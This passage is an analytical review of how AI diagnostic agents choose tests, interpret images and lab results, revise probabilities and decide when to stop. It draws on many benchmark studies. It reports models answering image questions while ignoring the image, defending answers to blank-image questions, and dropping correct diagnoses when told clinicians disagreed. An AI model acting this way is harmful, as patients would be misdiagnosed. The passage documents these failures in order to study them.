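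Better test choices don't have to cost more. *MedAction* (2026) priced the tests that models ordered in 100 hard cases, using US Medicare and Medicaid fees. Its trained model got 70% of the cases right at about $1,011 per case. OpenAI's o3-mini got 62% right at $1,162, with about the same number of turns. The untrained version of the MedAction model was cheapest, at $841, but got only 46% right, partly because it stopped sooner.

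### Leaving out the decisive test

The group that built DiagGym also measured how often models fail to ask for what they need, using MedR-Bench. In *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) took 957 published case reports, removed the test results and had five models request tests from a simulated patient. The models then diagnosed from what they had obtained and, in a separate run, from the complete evidence.

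| Model | Reference tests requested (one round) | Correct after one round | Correct after up to five rounds | Correct with complete evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 71.8% | 76.2% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 43.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% | 86.8% |
| Qwen-QwQ | 39.9% | 63.7% | 74.7% | 85.1% |
| Baichuan-M1 | 37.9% | 66.8% | 61.2% | 84.4% |
| o3-mini | 38.5% | 65.0% | 67.2% | 83.9% |

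Every model lost at least 10 points when it had to choose its own tests, even with several rounds. Extra rounds didn't recover the missing tests. DeepSeek-R1's share of the needed tests fell to 40.7%, and models often kept requesting results they already had or that the simulated patient had said were unavailable. Missing evidence also made the reasoning worse. With complete evidence, 95% of o3-mini's reasoning steps agreed with medical knowledge, compared with 83% when it had only the tests it had requested in one round.

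The low percentages for requested tests understate how well the models chose. The scoring compares their requests with every test in the case report, but DeepSeek-R1 got three-quarters of the diagnoses right with about two-fifths of those tests, so many of the others can't have been decisive. A sensible test also counts as a mistake if the original doctors didn't order it. However, the diagnoses may have been too easy, because the reply "unavailable" gives the same unintended clue that Nori and colleagues removed from their benchmark.

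All five models date from late 2024 or January 2025. The nearest evidence for current models is *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 31 models on 333 cases written by clinicians. Each model interviews a simulated patient, uses clinical tools and records a diagnosis. The clinicians specified in advance which actions each case requires. Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7% of cases correctly but completed all the required actions in only 44.1%. The corresponding figures were 87.4% and 39.3% for GPT-6 Astra, and the averages across all 31 models were 73.6% and 27.9%.

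A typical case has five required actions, which include fetching records and making referrals, and missing one of them fails the case. A model that completed each action 85% of the time, independently, would complete all five in 44% of cases, so these figures don't mean that Claude Opus 5 misses more than half of the tests it needs. It is more worrying that the two scores are only loosely connected. GPT-5.3-codex got 84.4% of the diagnoses right but completed the required actions in 8.7% of cases.

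*DDX-TRACE* (2026) also describes correct diagnoses that rest on insufficient testing. A model that diagnoses a pulmonary embolism without ordering a scan may be right about one patient, but it would give the same diagnosis to a patient with identical symptoms and no clot.

So current models are much better at diagnosing than at gathering the evidence that justifies a diagnosis. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, concludes that the main difficulty has moved from medical knowledge to finding and using the right evidence. *DynamicDx* also identifies acquiring evidence as the bottleneck.

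### Tests that can only agree with the favourite

A system can order many tests and learn almost nothing. Suppose A is the most likely diagnosis, at 50%, and the system orders a blood marker that is raised in 90% of people with A but also in 80% of people with B or C. A raised result moves the probability of A only from 50% to 53%, even though it looks like confirmation. Three independent results of this kind would bring it to 59%. The expected gain from the first test was 0.014 bits, about one-fiftieth of the expected gain from the perfect test for C.

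The mistake is to consider how often a test is positive in the favoured disease but not in the others. Calculating information gain prevents this, provided the probabilities are sound. If the system overrates the favoured disease, the calculation will be wrong too. Suppose it wrongly raises A to 95% and lowers C from 20% to 3%. Testing for C would have prevented 18 units of expected harm at 20%, but at 3% the figure falls to 2.7. If the test itself causes 5 units of harm, the system won't order it, and nothing will correct the 3%.

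ACTMED prompts the model to simulate results both for a patient who has the disease and for one who doesn't. This partly guards against simulating only the expected results.

It is hard to say how often language models order tests in this one-sided way, because MedR-Bench and DiagGym's reward check whether a test appears in the record. A test that could only have supported the leading diagnosis therefore gets the same credit as one that could have overturned it.

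### False alarms and the procedures that follow

Ordering every test would avoid missing the decisive one, but false positives add up, even in people with nothing wrong. A healthy person given 20 independent tests with 95% specificity has a 64% chance ($1 - 0.95^{20}$) of at least one false positive. The patients in DiagGym's training records had an average of 26 laboratory tests each, which at the same specificity would give a healthy person a 74% chance. Tests on one blood sample often go wrong together, so the real chance is somewhat lower. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues cite an estimate that 40 to 60% of diagnostic tests are unnecessary. A model that learns by imitating records will learn to order those too.

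Some unexpected results are real abnormalities unrelated to the patient's complaint, which doctors call incidental findings. *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey* cites estimates that up to 52% of imaging and laboratory tests produce one. In its example of a cascade, an odd electrocardiogram leads to a stress test and then to cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors thread a tube through a blood vessel to the heart, and the heart turns out to be healthy. Most of the 991 American internists surveyed said they had seen a cascade harm patients without turning up anything important. Because the survey relied on doctors' own reports, it is better evidence that cascades are a familiar problem than of how often a given test starts one.

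In a UK Biobank study of 1,000 healthy volunteers, described in *A Just Standard*, radiologists reviewed every research scan and found potentially serious abnormalities in 179 people. Follow-up led to a serious diagnosis, such as a tumour, in 21 of them. The other 158 were false alarms. Nearly everyone with a finding had a clinical assessment, which led to many investigations and procedures that proved unnecessary. Many participants reported effects on their emotional well-being, finances or work, and most of them had nothing serious.

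The researchers also tried a lighter check, in which the radiographers who took the scans flagged suspicious ones for a radiologist. This produced 13 false alarms but missed 16 of the 21 serious diagnoses. Compared with this check, full review caused about nine extra false alarms for each extra serious diagnosis. The counts don't measure how much early treatment helped those 16 people, so they can't establish whether full review was worthwhile. Patients with symptoms are more likely to be ill than these volunteers, so a larger share of their abnormal results will reflect real illness.

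A staged system faces the same choice whenever a scan for one disease shows something else. If it orders a test for every incidental finding, it can start a cascade without a doctor deciding that the first finding mattered. Its MedR-Bench score would hardly reflect the harm, because an unnecessary catheterisation lowers precision by the same amount as an unnecessary blood count.

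## Reading images, laboratory values and reports

Ordering the right test helps only if the system reads the result correctly, and a single patient can have many results. The 574 emergency patients in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) had an average of 36 different blood values each, plus one or two scans and a microbiology test.

Laboratories print a blood test result as a number next to a reference range, which usually covers 95% of healthy people. An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Scans and pathology slides (thin slices of tissue viewed under a microscope) are images, and a specialist usually writes a free-text report on them.

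### The image or a description of it

Developers can give a model the image itself or a description written by a specialist or another model. As in a fixed chain, later stages never receive a finding that the description leaves out. A model given the image has to spot such findings itself, usually without earlier scans for comparison. Large images also lose detail before they reach the model. A digitised pathology slide can contain billions of pixels, so software has to shrink it or select small areas, and either step can lose a few cancer cells.

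Many simulations, including the first experiments in *AgentClinic*, a simulated clinic, give every result as text, so the models don't have to interpret images. This makes the models look more capable than they are. Buckley and colleagues concluded in 2025 that models that rival expert doctors on written cases still struggle to interpret images.

*DynamicDx* compared diagnosis from video with diagnosis from written descriptions, using 71 videos of patients with neurological signs such as tremor. Five models diagnosed about as well from their own descriptions as from the videos (between 2.8 points worse and 1.4 points better). With a clinician's description instead, their accuracy rose by 1.4 to 32.4 points. So the models lost little accuracy by putting the videos into words, and more by failing to see what the videos showed. They also did about as well with the frames in random order, which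 suggests that they made little use of movement. Some of the clinicians' advantage may be hindsight, because the annotators who defined the visible signs also had the case reports. A neurologist who saw only the clips recognised the sign in 7 of the 71.

### How a reading goes wrong

A model can miss a finding or put it in the wrong place. If it reports a collapsed lung on the right when the collapse is on the left, a doctor who relies on it could put a drain into the healthy side. Models misread written reports too. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini models to turn much of the text in hospital discharge summaries into tables. Doctors who checked a sample found 92.2% of the entries for test results correct, the lowest of the ten sections they checked. If the errors were independent, a summary with ten test results would have no errors in them only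 44% of the time.

A model can also ignore the image and answer from the accompanying text. If a patient has a fever and a cough but a clear chest X-ray, the model may still report pneumonia, because pneumonia often went with those symptoms in its training data. It may also invent a finding, such as a raised ST segment, a sign of a heart attack, on a normal ECG. The patient could then have an urgent heart procedure they don't need.

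An AI system can misread a laboratory value by overlooking its unit or applying the wrong normal range. D-dimer is a blood marker that rises when clots break down, and in low-risk patients a value below 500 ng/mL usually excludes a clot in the lung. But laboratories report D-dimer in two kinds of unit, and that limit applies to only one. Values in the other unit are about half as large, so a result of 400 is equivalent to about 800 in the first. A system that overlooked the unit would wrongly treat this result as low enough to exclude a clot. Normal ranges also depend on the patient. For example, a haemoglobin of 12.5 g/dL is normal for most women but low for most men.

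A system can misdiagnose a patient if it treats a missing result as a negative one. Suppose a patient with chest pain has a 20% chance of having a heart attack, and the system orders a troponin test, which detects damage to heart muscle, but the laboratory can't run it. If the system treats this as a negative result from a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity, its estimate drops to 2.7%, even though no test was done. In *VeriDx*, Cao and Chen (2026) describe a program that checks a model's reasoning and marks missing evidence as unresolved, not negative. In the benchmark that Schwethelm and colleagues built, the laboratory tool returns an explicit message when it can't perform a test. Free-text reports are harder to handle, because when a report doesn't mention the gallbladder, the gallbladder may have looked normal or may not have been examined.

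Some results are wrong before they reach a model. If a nurse swaps the labels on two patients' blood tubes, each patient gets an accurate measurement of the other's blood. A model can catch this only by comparing the result with other information, such as the patient's earlier values. A haemoglobin that has halved overnight in someone who isn't bleeding should raise suspicion. Samples can also be damaged. Red cells that burst in the tube release potassium, so a healthy person's potassium can look dangerously high. In both cases the test should be repeated.

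### Laboratory values in 2024 and since

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, ran an early large test on real results. They used the records of 2,400 patients who came to a Boston emergency department with abdominal pain. All had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The model received the patient's history and had to request examination findings, laboratory values and radiology reports until it gave a diagnosis. Data-use rules barred GPT-4 and other models that run on outside servers, so the researchers tested Meta's Llama 2 and models derived from it.

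| Model | Correct with all information supplied | Correct when gathering its own | Low values recognised | High values recognised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% | 26.5% | 50.1% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% | 70.2% | 77.2% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% | 45.8% | 24.1% |

The last two columns come from a separate exercise in which the model received each laboratory value with its reference range and had to state whether the value was below, within or above that range. This only requires comparing numbers, so a model should score 100%. Removing the normal values from the records generally improved the models' diagnoses, which suggests that they couldn't pick out the abnormal ones themselves.

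Hager and colleagues also found that rearranging the same examination findings, laboratory values and scan reports changed Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 points. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the results doesn't affect the final probability, so this variation was a fault in the model. Users couldn't fix it by choosing one order, because the best order differed by disease.

Newer models do much better on the same kind of data. In *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that keeps notes on past cases and consults them for new ones. It reached 90.4% accuracy on 80 of Hager and colleagues' patients while choosing its own tests. Four doctors who were given all the information had averaged 88.8% on those patients. But the agent's notes came from other patients in the same dataset, who all had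 one of the same four diseases, and this gave it an advantage.

Ferber and colleagues tested their agent, MIRA, on 311 patients with eight diseases from the same hospital's database. It diagnosed 87.8% of them correctly, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians who used the same simulated record system. MIRA requested about half of the blood values in each record and the physicians requested 28%, so part of its lead may come from requesting more. In November 2026, Schwethelm and colleagues, including Hager, published a larger benchmark with 10,000 cases and 19 conditions. The larger models got 82 to 88% right, and a small one with 2 billion parameters got 51.3%.

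These scores make it unlikely that current models misread laboratory values as often as Llama 2 did. But they measure final diagnoses, so they don't show how often a model misreads a value or whether the order of results still matters. They are also probably higher than the same models would score in an ordinary emergency department, because the researchers selected cases whose records contained the evidence for a diagnosis. In all of these studies, the models received radiologists' written findings instead of the scans, so they didn't have to interpret the images themselves. Among Hager and colleagues' appendicitis patients, 82.7% of the radiology reports stated that the appendix was dilated, enlarged or filled with fluid.

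### Whether models use the images they receive

A model can answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) explains how models learn such shortcuts. If a wording almost always appears with the answer "yes" in the training data, a model can learn to answer "yes" without locating anything in the picture. Researchers can detect this by removing or replacing the image.

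*JMed48k* (2026) reports the results of removing images from Japanese medical licensing questions for 20 models. Let $p_{10}$ be the share of questions that a model answers correctly only with the image, and $p_{01}$ the share that it answers correctly only without it. The net effect of the images is then

$$\text{accuracy with images} - \text{accuracy without} = p_{10} - p_{01}$$

Proprietary models had a large $p_{10}$ and a small $p_{01}$, so the images helped them. Models built for medicine got most of their correct answers with or without the image. When the answer choices were part of the image, the medical models scored no better than chance.

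*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent test. The researchers asked 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then swapped each X-ray for one with the opposite answer. Unlike a blank image, each replacement was an ordinary X-ray with a known correct answer, so a model that read X-rays perfectly would change its answer every time. Four systems used the image but kept about half of their originally correct answers after the swap. Another answered "yes" whatever the X-ray showed, and a sixth system changed its answers, but not in line with the correct ones.

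A medical model that received only the text of the questions scored 55.3%, higher than two of the systems that had the X-rays. On questions that required the image, the best system beat this text-only model by only 10.4% in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on "yes" and "no" cases. The pattern was the same on a second collection of X-rays. The test covers only chest X-rays and yes-or-no questions, so it doesn't measure how well models use other images. But the results suggest that these systems would often fail to notice if a hospital attached the wrong patient's X-ray to a record.

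Consistent answers can be misleading, because a model that makes little use of the image will also give them. *PSF-Med* (2026) measured how often models change their answers when someone rewords the question, and MedGemma-27B, Google's medical model, rarely did. But its answers also agreed 84 to 89% of the time with those it gave without the real image.

A written report can also make a model rely less on the image. *ModaLens* (2026) tested MedGemma-27B on 3,199 chest X-ray cases that included the radiologist's report, swapping the image but leaving the report unchanged. The swap affected the answers more when the researchers blocked the model's access to the report from the early layers of its network. Giving a model both the image and the report therefore doesn't guarantee a second reading of the image.

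### AMIE with photographs, tracings and documents

In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026), Saab, Freyberg and colleagues tested image reading as part of a whole consultation. They extended Google's AMIE to ask for images and documents during a text chat. This version runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash and keeps a patient profile, a list of missing information and a differential diagnosis that the patient doesn't see at first. It uses these to decide when to ask for a photograph or an ECG, and it can ask for another angle or better lighting. It then describes what the image shows, such as the shape and colour of a rash or the rate and rhythm of an ECG, before it continues.

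Actors played patients in 105 scenarios built around skin photographs, ECGs or documents such as laboratory reports. Each scenario took place twice, once with AMIE and once with one of 19 primary care physicians, and the actors didn't know which they were consulting. Three specialists judged each consultation. AMIE did better than the physicians on 7 of 9 measures of how it handled the images and documents, and on 29 of 32 other measures.

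AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate overall. Within each type of material, its lead was statistically significant only for documents, which are mostly text. Its lead on ECGs and skin photographs could have been due to chance, though the number of scenarios was small. AMIE does seem to be weaker with ECGs. In automated tests with simulated patients, its first diagnosis was right in 98% of document cases, 84% of cases from one set of skin photographs and 28% of ECG cases.

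Half of the ECG and document scenarios used smartphone photographs of a screen, to imitate what patients send. Poor image quality made both AMIE and the physicians less accurate, but it affected AMIE less. When specialists noticed that AMIE or a physician had reported something not in the image, the diagnosis was more often wrong, especially for the physicians.

Saab and colleagues argue that AMIE's advantage came partly from the images, because its diagnoses were more accurate when specialists judged that it had used them properly. This is weaker evidence than an image swap, since an easy case can make both the image use and the diagnosis better. The scenarios were also somewhat artificial. The researchers had histories written to fit existing photographs and ECGs, so that a diagnosis would require both the history and the image, and the physicians had to work by text chat. The underlying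 model is now old, and Google Research's *AMIE gains vision* reports that early experiments with its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, pointed to further improvement.

### What a confident summary hides

Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of a clot in the lung before a CT scan. The scan is blurred and shows a shadow that is 1.5 times as common in people with a clot as in people without one, so the probability should rise to 27%. But the image model writes "clot in the right lung", and the next stage treats this as a positive result from a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity, which gives a probability of 69%. The arithmetic is correct, but the image model would have written the same words for a sharp scan with an unmistakable clot. Every later stage that works from the summary also uses the 69%, and none of them can detect the blur without going back to the image.

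Radiologists often express doubt with words such as "possible" or "cannot exclude", but a model that shortens their report can drop these words. Doubt can also be lost before a model reads anything. Schwethelm and colleagues point out that discharge summaries may omit the uncertainty and competing hypotheses that doctors had during treatment. A benchmark built from such summaries gives models clearer evidence than the doctors had.

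Questioning the model afterwards doesn't reliably bring the doubt back. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) tested a model on 60 Italian medical exam questions, with either the real image or a blank one, and then challenged its answers. Vague expressions of doubt led it to change 62.5% of the answers given with the real image and 51.8% of those given with the blank one, so it defended answers given without a real image at least as firmly as the others. It had noted that the image was blank on 35 of the 60 questions, but it declined to answer only 4 to 6 of them, and it answered those too when pressed.

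The summary therefore has to include the doubt from the start. For the blurred scan, the image model could report a possible clot, the poor image quality and the factor of 1.5. The factor is more useful to the next stage than a probability of 27%, which already includes the 20% from before the scan and could lead the system to count that information twice.

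## Revising the diagnosis and deciding when to stop

Each new result should change the probability of every disease on the list, including diseases the test wasn't ordered for. Suppose diseases A, B and C have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a blood test comes back abnormal. This result occurs in 10% of people with A and 60% of people with B or C. By Bayes' rule, the system multiplies each disease's probability by how common the result is in that disease, which gives 5%, 18% and 12%. These add up to 35%, so the system divides each by 0.35 to bring the total back to 100%. A falls to 14%, B rises to 51% and C rises to 34%.

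The 35% is useful in itself because it is how often the result should turn up in such patients if the list of diseases is complete. If only 2% of people with each of A, B and C had this result, the revision would leave the three probabilities unchanged, although none of the diseases explains the result. Including the reserve for "something else" described earlier makes this problem visible. If the reserve is 10% and the result occurs in 30% of people with other diseases, the reserve rises to 63%, and the system should look for new candidates.

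*MedClarify* (2026) describes an agent that does this calculation after every answer from the patient. Asking a language model for new confidence scores each time instead can change the ranking in ways the evidence doesn't justify. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives a plain-language standard for models that don't calculate: a revision should match the direction and strength of the evidence, allow for how common each disease is, and avoid counting related findings twice.

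### Two results that share a mistake

Counting the same evidence twice can make a diagnosis seem much more certain than it is. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity was positive for 90 ill patients and 90 healthy ones. If a second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, it is positive for 81 of those ill patients and 9 of the healthy ones, so the probability of disease after two positive results rises from 50% to 90%. If the second test always gives the same result as the first, all 180 patients test positive again and the probability stays at 50%.

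Partial dependence is nearly as bad. If the second test repeats the first one's answer in half of the patients and is independent in the rest, two positive results give only 63%. A correct revision multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{P(\text{second positive} \mid \text{first positive, ill})}{P(\text{second positive} \mid \text{first positive, healthy})}$$

This ratio is 9 for independent tests, 1.7 for the half-dependent ones and 1 for a pure repeat.

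Pieces of evidence in a staged diagnostic system can easily depend on each other. A model that tends to mistake old scars for tumours can make the same mistake on both a chest X-ray and a CT scan. A radiology report that mentions a "known nodule" may be repeating an earlier misreading. Two raised liver enzymes can both come from an injured muscle. An agent also finds its own earlier conclusions in the conversation, which rest on findings it has already counted.

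Models seem to discount plainly repeated evidence. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, asked models to estimate the risk that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. Adding redundant evidence left the main model's estimate unchanged in 97% of cases. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) got a less reassuring result in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, where they added either a repeated finding or irrelevant text to a case. The model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5 to 34.4% of comparisons, although neither contained new evidence. When two scans are misread in the same way, the shared mistake is harder to catch than a repeat because the results look like two separate findings.

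### Holding on too long and stopping too soon

Anchoring means holding to an early hypothesis when later findings count against it. An anchored system may keep ordering tests but interpret each result as support for its first guess. Premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before gathering the evidence needed to justify it. A system that makes this error may have revised its list of possible diagnoses well until it stopped.

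Zeng and Zhang tested for anchoring by changing a patient's earlier risk estimate while keeping the current record the same. Raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by an average of 26 percentage points. Some influence is reasonable, since an earlier estimate can reflect findings that are no longer in view. But when the model received its own earlier estimates, its error grew in 46% of cases and shrank in 30%. Strong signs of worsening raised its estimates by 45 points, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered them by only 26. All eight models tested did worse on average when they saw their earlier estimates. But they were small models, and the main one predicted ventilation barely better than chance, so the effects may not be the same size in stronger models.

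VivaBench, described in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025), tests how models revise a diagnosis during a work-up. It turns 990 published case reports into oral exams. A model questions and examines a simulated patient, gives a provisional diagnosis with a confidence score, orders tests and then gives a final diagnosis. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked the exact diagnosis first in 17% of cases before the tests and 35% after them. When given all the information at once, it did so in 69%.

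Much of that gap comes from questions the model never asked and tests it never ordered, so poor revision can't explain all of it. Chiu and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures by cause. It attributed 348 to poor hypotheses, 291 to premature closure and 90 to inadequate testing. The models changed their lists considerably. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped about three of its provisional diagnoses, added two and kept fewer than one. Grok 3 Mini kept the most, 2.7, and its accuracy improved the least. Five of the six models became more confident in the diagnoses they kept, by 5 to 12 points on average. Confidence should rise somewhat when tests rule out the alternatives, but here it tended to rise whether or not the diagnosis was right.

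Later work suggests that strong models are more prone to premature closure than to anchoring. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) split 1,035 exam-style cases into pieces and revealed them one at a time. The 11 models saw the question and answer options first and were told to wait until they had enough information, but they gave more than half of their answers within the first two turns. The table shows accuracy on the largest set of cases for three of the models.

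| Model | All information at once | First answer | Last answer, after all the pieces | Question withheld until the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| Med42-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |

Laboratory results were especially likely to trigger an early answer. GPT-5-mini's early answers did no lasting harm because it corrected them as more evidence arrived. Med42-70B, an older medical model, ended up 11 points lower when it had answered early, which is consistent with anchoring. But the strong models recovered only because the evaluation kept supplying evidence after they had answered. A staged system stops ordering tests once it commits to a diagnosis, so it can't correct itself this way.

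Feng and colleagues showed models 1,050 published cases one finding at a time and did not let them change their first answer. For each case, they marked the point at which the evidence singled out one of ten candidate diagnoses. Qwen3.8-27B answered before that point in 37% of cases, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B did so in 99%. Letting models reason at length before each reply made early answers more common, and all seven models tested that way answered early in at least 94% of cases. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.8 answered early in only 11% of cases but never answered at all in 60%, although it was right about 85% of the time when it did answer.

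The order of the findings also mattered, as it had for Llama 2 in Hager and colleagues' study. Rearranging the early findings changed the outcome in 29 to 53% of cases. Yet when a model reached the marked point under both orders, it gave the ten candidate diagnoses nearly the same probabilities. So for these models, much of the instability came from the decision to stop.

Models also give an answer when none of the options is correct. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from exam questions and allowed models to decline to answer. GPT-5.4 still chose an answer 64% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 81% of the time. A prompt that encouraged caution reduced the average rate across five models from about 70% to 48%. When open-ended questions lacked important details, the models answered too soon in 5 to 36%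 of cases that sounded urgent and 73 to 96% of those that sounded harmless. This pattern is worrying because dangerous diseases often begin with harmless-sounding complaints.

Efforts to reduce anchoring can go too far, because models also abandon correct diagnoses without good reason. In *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), seven models diagnosed each case from all the evidence and were then told that other people favoured a particular wrong diagnosis. On the largest set of cases, average accuracy was 51.5% when the opinion came from medically untrained neighbours and 29.8% when it came from experienced clinicians. Clinicians' opinions generally deserve more weight, but these clinicians offered no new findings. An opinion based on the same record is not independent evidence, so it should count for less than a new test result.

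### When to test, treat or do nothing

When Feng and colleagues stopped models from answering until the evidence was sufficient, accuracy rose by 30 to 48 points in the cases the models had previously answered early. A working system can't use this method because nobody tells it when the evidence is sufficient, so it needs its own rule for stopping.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) bases the decision to stop testing on what the doctor would do next. A test is worth doing only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the "testing threshold", the disease is too unlikely to justify either the test or the treatment. Above the "test-treatment threshold", it is so likely that the doctor should treat without testing further.

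Let $b$ be the benefit of treating someone who is ill, $l$ the harm of treating someone who isn't, and $t$ the harm and cost of the test. At the lower threshold, the benefit from true positives just balances the harm from false positives and from the test itself. At the upper one, the unnecessary treatment that the test prevents just balances the harm from false negatives and from the test. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the resulting formulas:

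$$p_{\text{test}} = \frac{(1 - \text{specificity}) \times l + t}{(1 - \text{specificity}) \times l + \text{sensitivity} \times b}$$

$$p_{\text{treat}} = \frac{\text{specificity} \times l - t}{\text{specificity} \times l + (1 - \text{sensitivity}) \times b}$$

Take disease C from the earlier example, for which $b$ is 90 units and $l$ is 30. Suppose that the test now has 90% sensitivity and specificity and does 2 units of harm. Then

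$$p_{\text{test}} = \frac{3 + 2}{3 + 81} = 6\%, \qquad p_{\text{treat}} = \frac{27 - 2}{27 + 9} = 69\%$$

If the test did 10 units of harm, the range of disease probabilities in which it is worth doing would shrink to between 15% and 47%. If it did more than 18 units, it would never be worth doing, and doctors would treat anyone whose probability of disease was above 25%, which is $l/(l + b)$.

If a patient's probability of C is 10%, which is above 6%, the system orders the test. A negative result lowers the probability to 1.2% and ends the search, while a positive result raises it to 50% and calls for another test. If the second test is independent of the first and also positive, the probability reaches 90% and treatment should start. But if the second test would repeat any mistake the first one made, the probability stays at 50% and the patient needs a different test. A system that miscalculates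 the probability as 90% and treats at this point does 7 more units of harm per patient, on average, than one that orders an independent test first.

The formulas cover one disease and one remaining test. A real patient has several possible diseases, each with its own thresholds, and a system may need to treat one while still testing for another.

### How far to trust a model's probabilities

Thresholds work only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 80% of the diagnoses given 80% confidence are right. If a model assigns disease C a probability of 75% when the true figure is 50%, the system skips a test it should have ordered. Small errors matter most at the lower threshold. If the model assigns C 4% when the true figure is 8%, an error of only four points makes the system stop looking for C.

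Researchers often summarise calibration as the expected calibration error. They group diagnoses by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to 60 diagnoses, of which 75% are correct, and 60% confidence to another 40, of which 60% are correct. The gaps are 15 and 0 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 9 points.

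Feng and colleagues measured far larger errors. For seven models, the gap ranged from 31 points for Qwen3.8-27B to 78 for Qwen3-14B, and it widened in all seven when they reasoned at length. These figures come from the probabilities that the models assigned internally to the ten candidates, often before the evidence was sufficient, which is the same situation in which a staged system has to decide whether to stop.

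Models were also overconfident on other benchmarks. On VivaBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average confidence in its final diagnoses was 77%, but its first choice was exactly right in only 35% of cases. Part of this gap comes from strict scoring, which gave no credit for near misses. In *DDX-TRACE*, several open-weight and medical models scored below zero on a measure of how well their confidence matched the acceptable diagnoses, while Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 0.53. Even when these weaker models listed a plausible diagnosis, they often gave too much probability to the wrong ones.

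There may be no general way to get a trustworthy confidence score from a model. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 methods as the share of patient information rose from 1% to 100%. Some methods that asked the model to state its confidence did well on two datasets and poorly on the third. The paper's own method checks which typical signs of the disease are present, missing or contradicted, and its scores tracked accuracy better. But even scores that rank diagnoses correctly can all be too high, so they would need adjusting before a system could compare them with a threshold.

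Developers can adjust a model's stated confidence by comparing it with how often the model was right about past patients. If only 60% of the diagnoses that a model gave 90% confidence were right, the system should treat "90%" as 60%. The correction has to be based on similar patients at the same stage of the work-up, since a model may be less reliable after two findings than after twenty. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, but the models they tested did poorly enough that a hospital shouldn't let a model's unadjusted confidence decide when to stop testing.

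### Searches that end at the first negative

Some designs run a later test only if the earlier results keep a disease probable. In the simplest version, the system does the second test only after a positive first one and treats only if both are positive. The opposite rule does the second test only after a negative first one and treats if either is positive. For the 1,000 patients above, two independent tests give these results:

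| Rule | Second tests done | Ill patients missed | Healthy patients treated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop at the first negative | 180 | 19 | 9 |
| Stop at the first positive | 820 | 1 | 171 |

Stopping at the first negative saves 820 second tests and spares many healthy people from treatment, but it misses nearly a fifth of the ill patients. Sensitivities multiply under this rule, so a third test of the same kind would raise the number missed from 19 to 27. Böttcher and Felder point out that swapping the order of the tests changes the cost but not the accuracy, so it makes sense to start with a cheap, safe test that will often end the testing. They assume the tests are independent and warn that real results may be correlated.

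In *Mapis*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind for polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder that affects about 10% of women of reproductive age. The diagnosis requires two of three features (irregular periods, high levels of male hormones and a typical appearance of the ovaries on ultrasound) and the exclusion of other causes. One agent checks the patient's periods and looks for visible signs of excess hormones, then checks the blood values if necessary. A second agent assesses the ultrasound findings only if exactly one of the first two features is present. If neither is present, the ultrasound can't bring the total to two, so the system stops.

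This logic is sound as long as the first readings are right. Suppose a woman has irregular periods and polycystic ovaries, which are enough for the diagnosis, but normal hormones. If the first agent misreads her periods as regular, the system finds neither of the first two criteria met and rules out the syndrome without looking at the ultrasound findings that could have raised doubts.

On 170 patients from a hospital in Shenzhen, Mapis had an accuracy of 91.8% and a sensitivity of 93.5%. A version that gave the whole assessment to a single agent had a sensitivity of 84.9%, so dividing the work into steps didn't make the system miss more patients overall. But He and colleagues didn't test Mapis without early stopping, so the number of patients missed because of early stopping is unknown. They also couldn't measure whether stopping early would reduce the number of medical tests, because every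 patient already had a complete record. Early stopping saved only computation, and Mapis still took about four times as long per case as a single agent.

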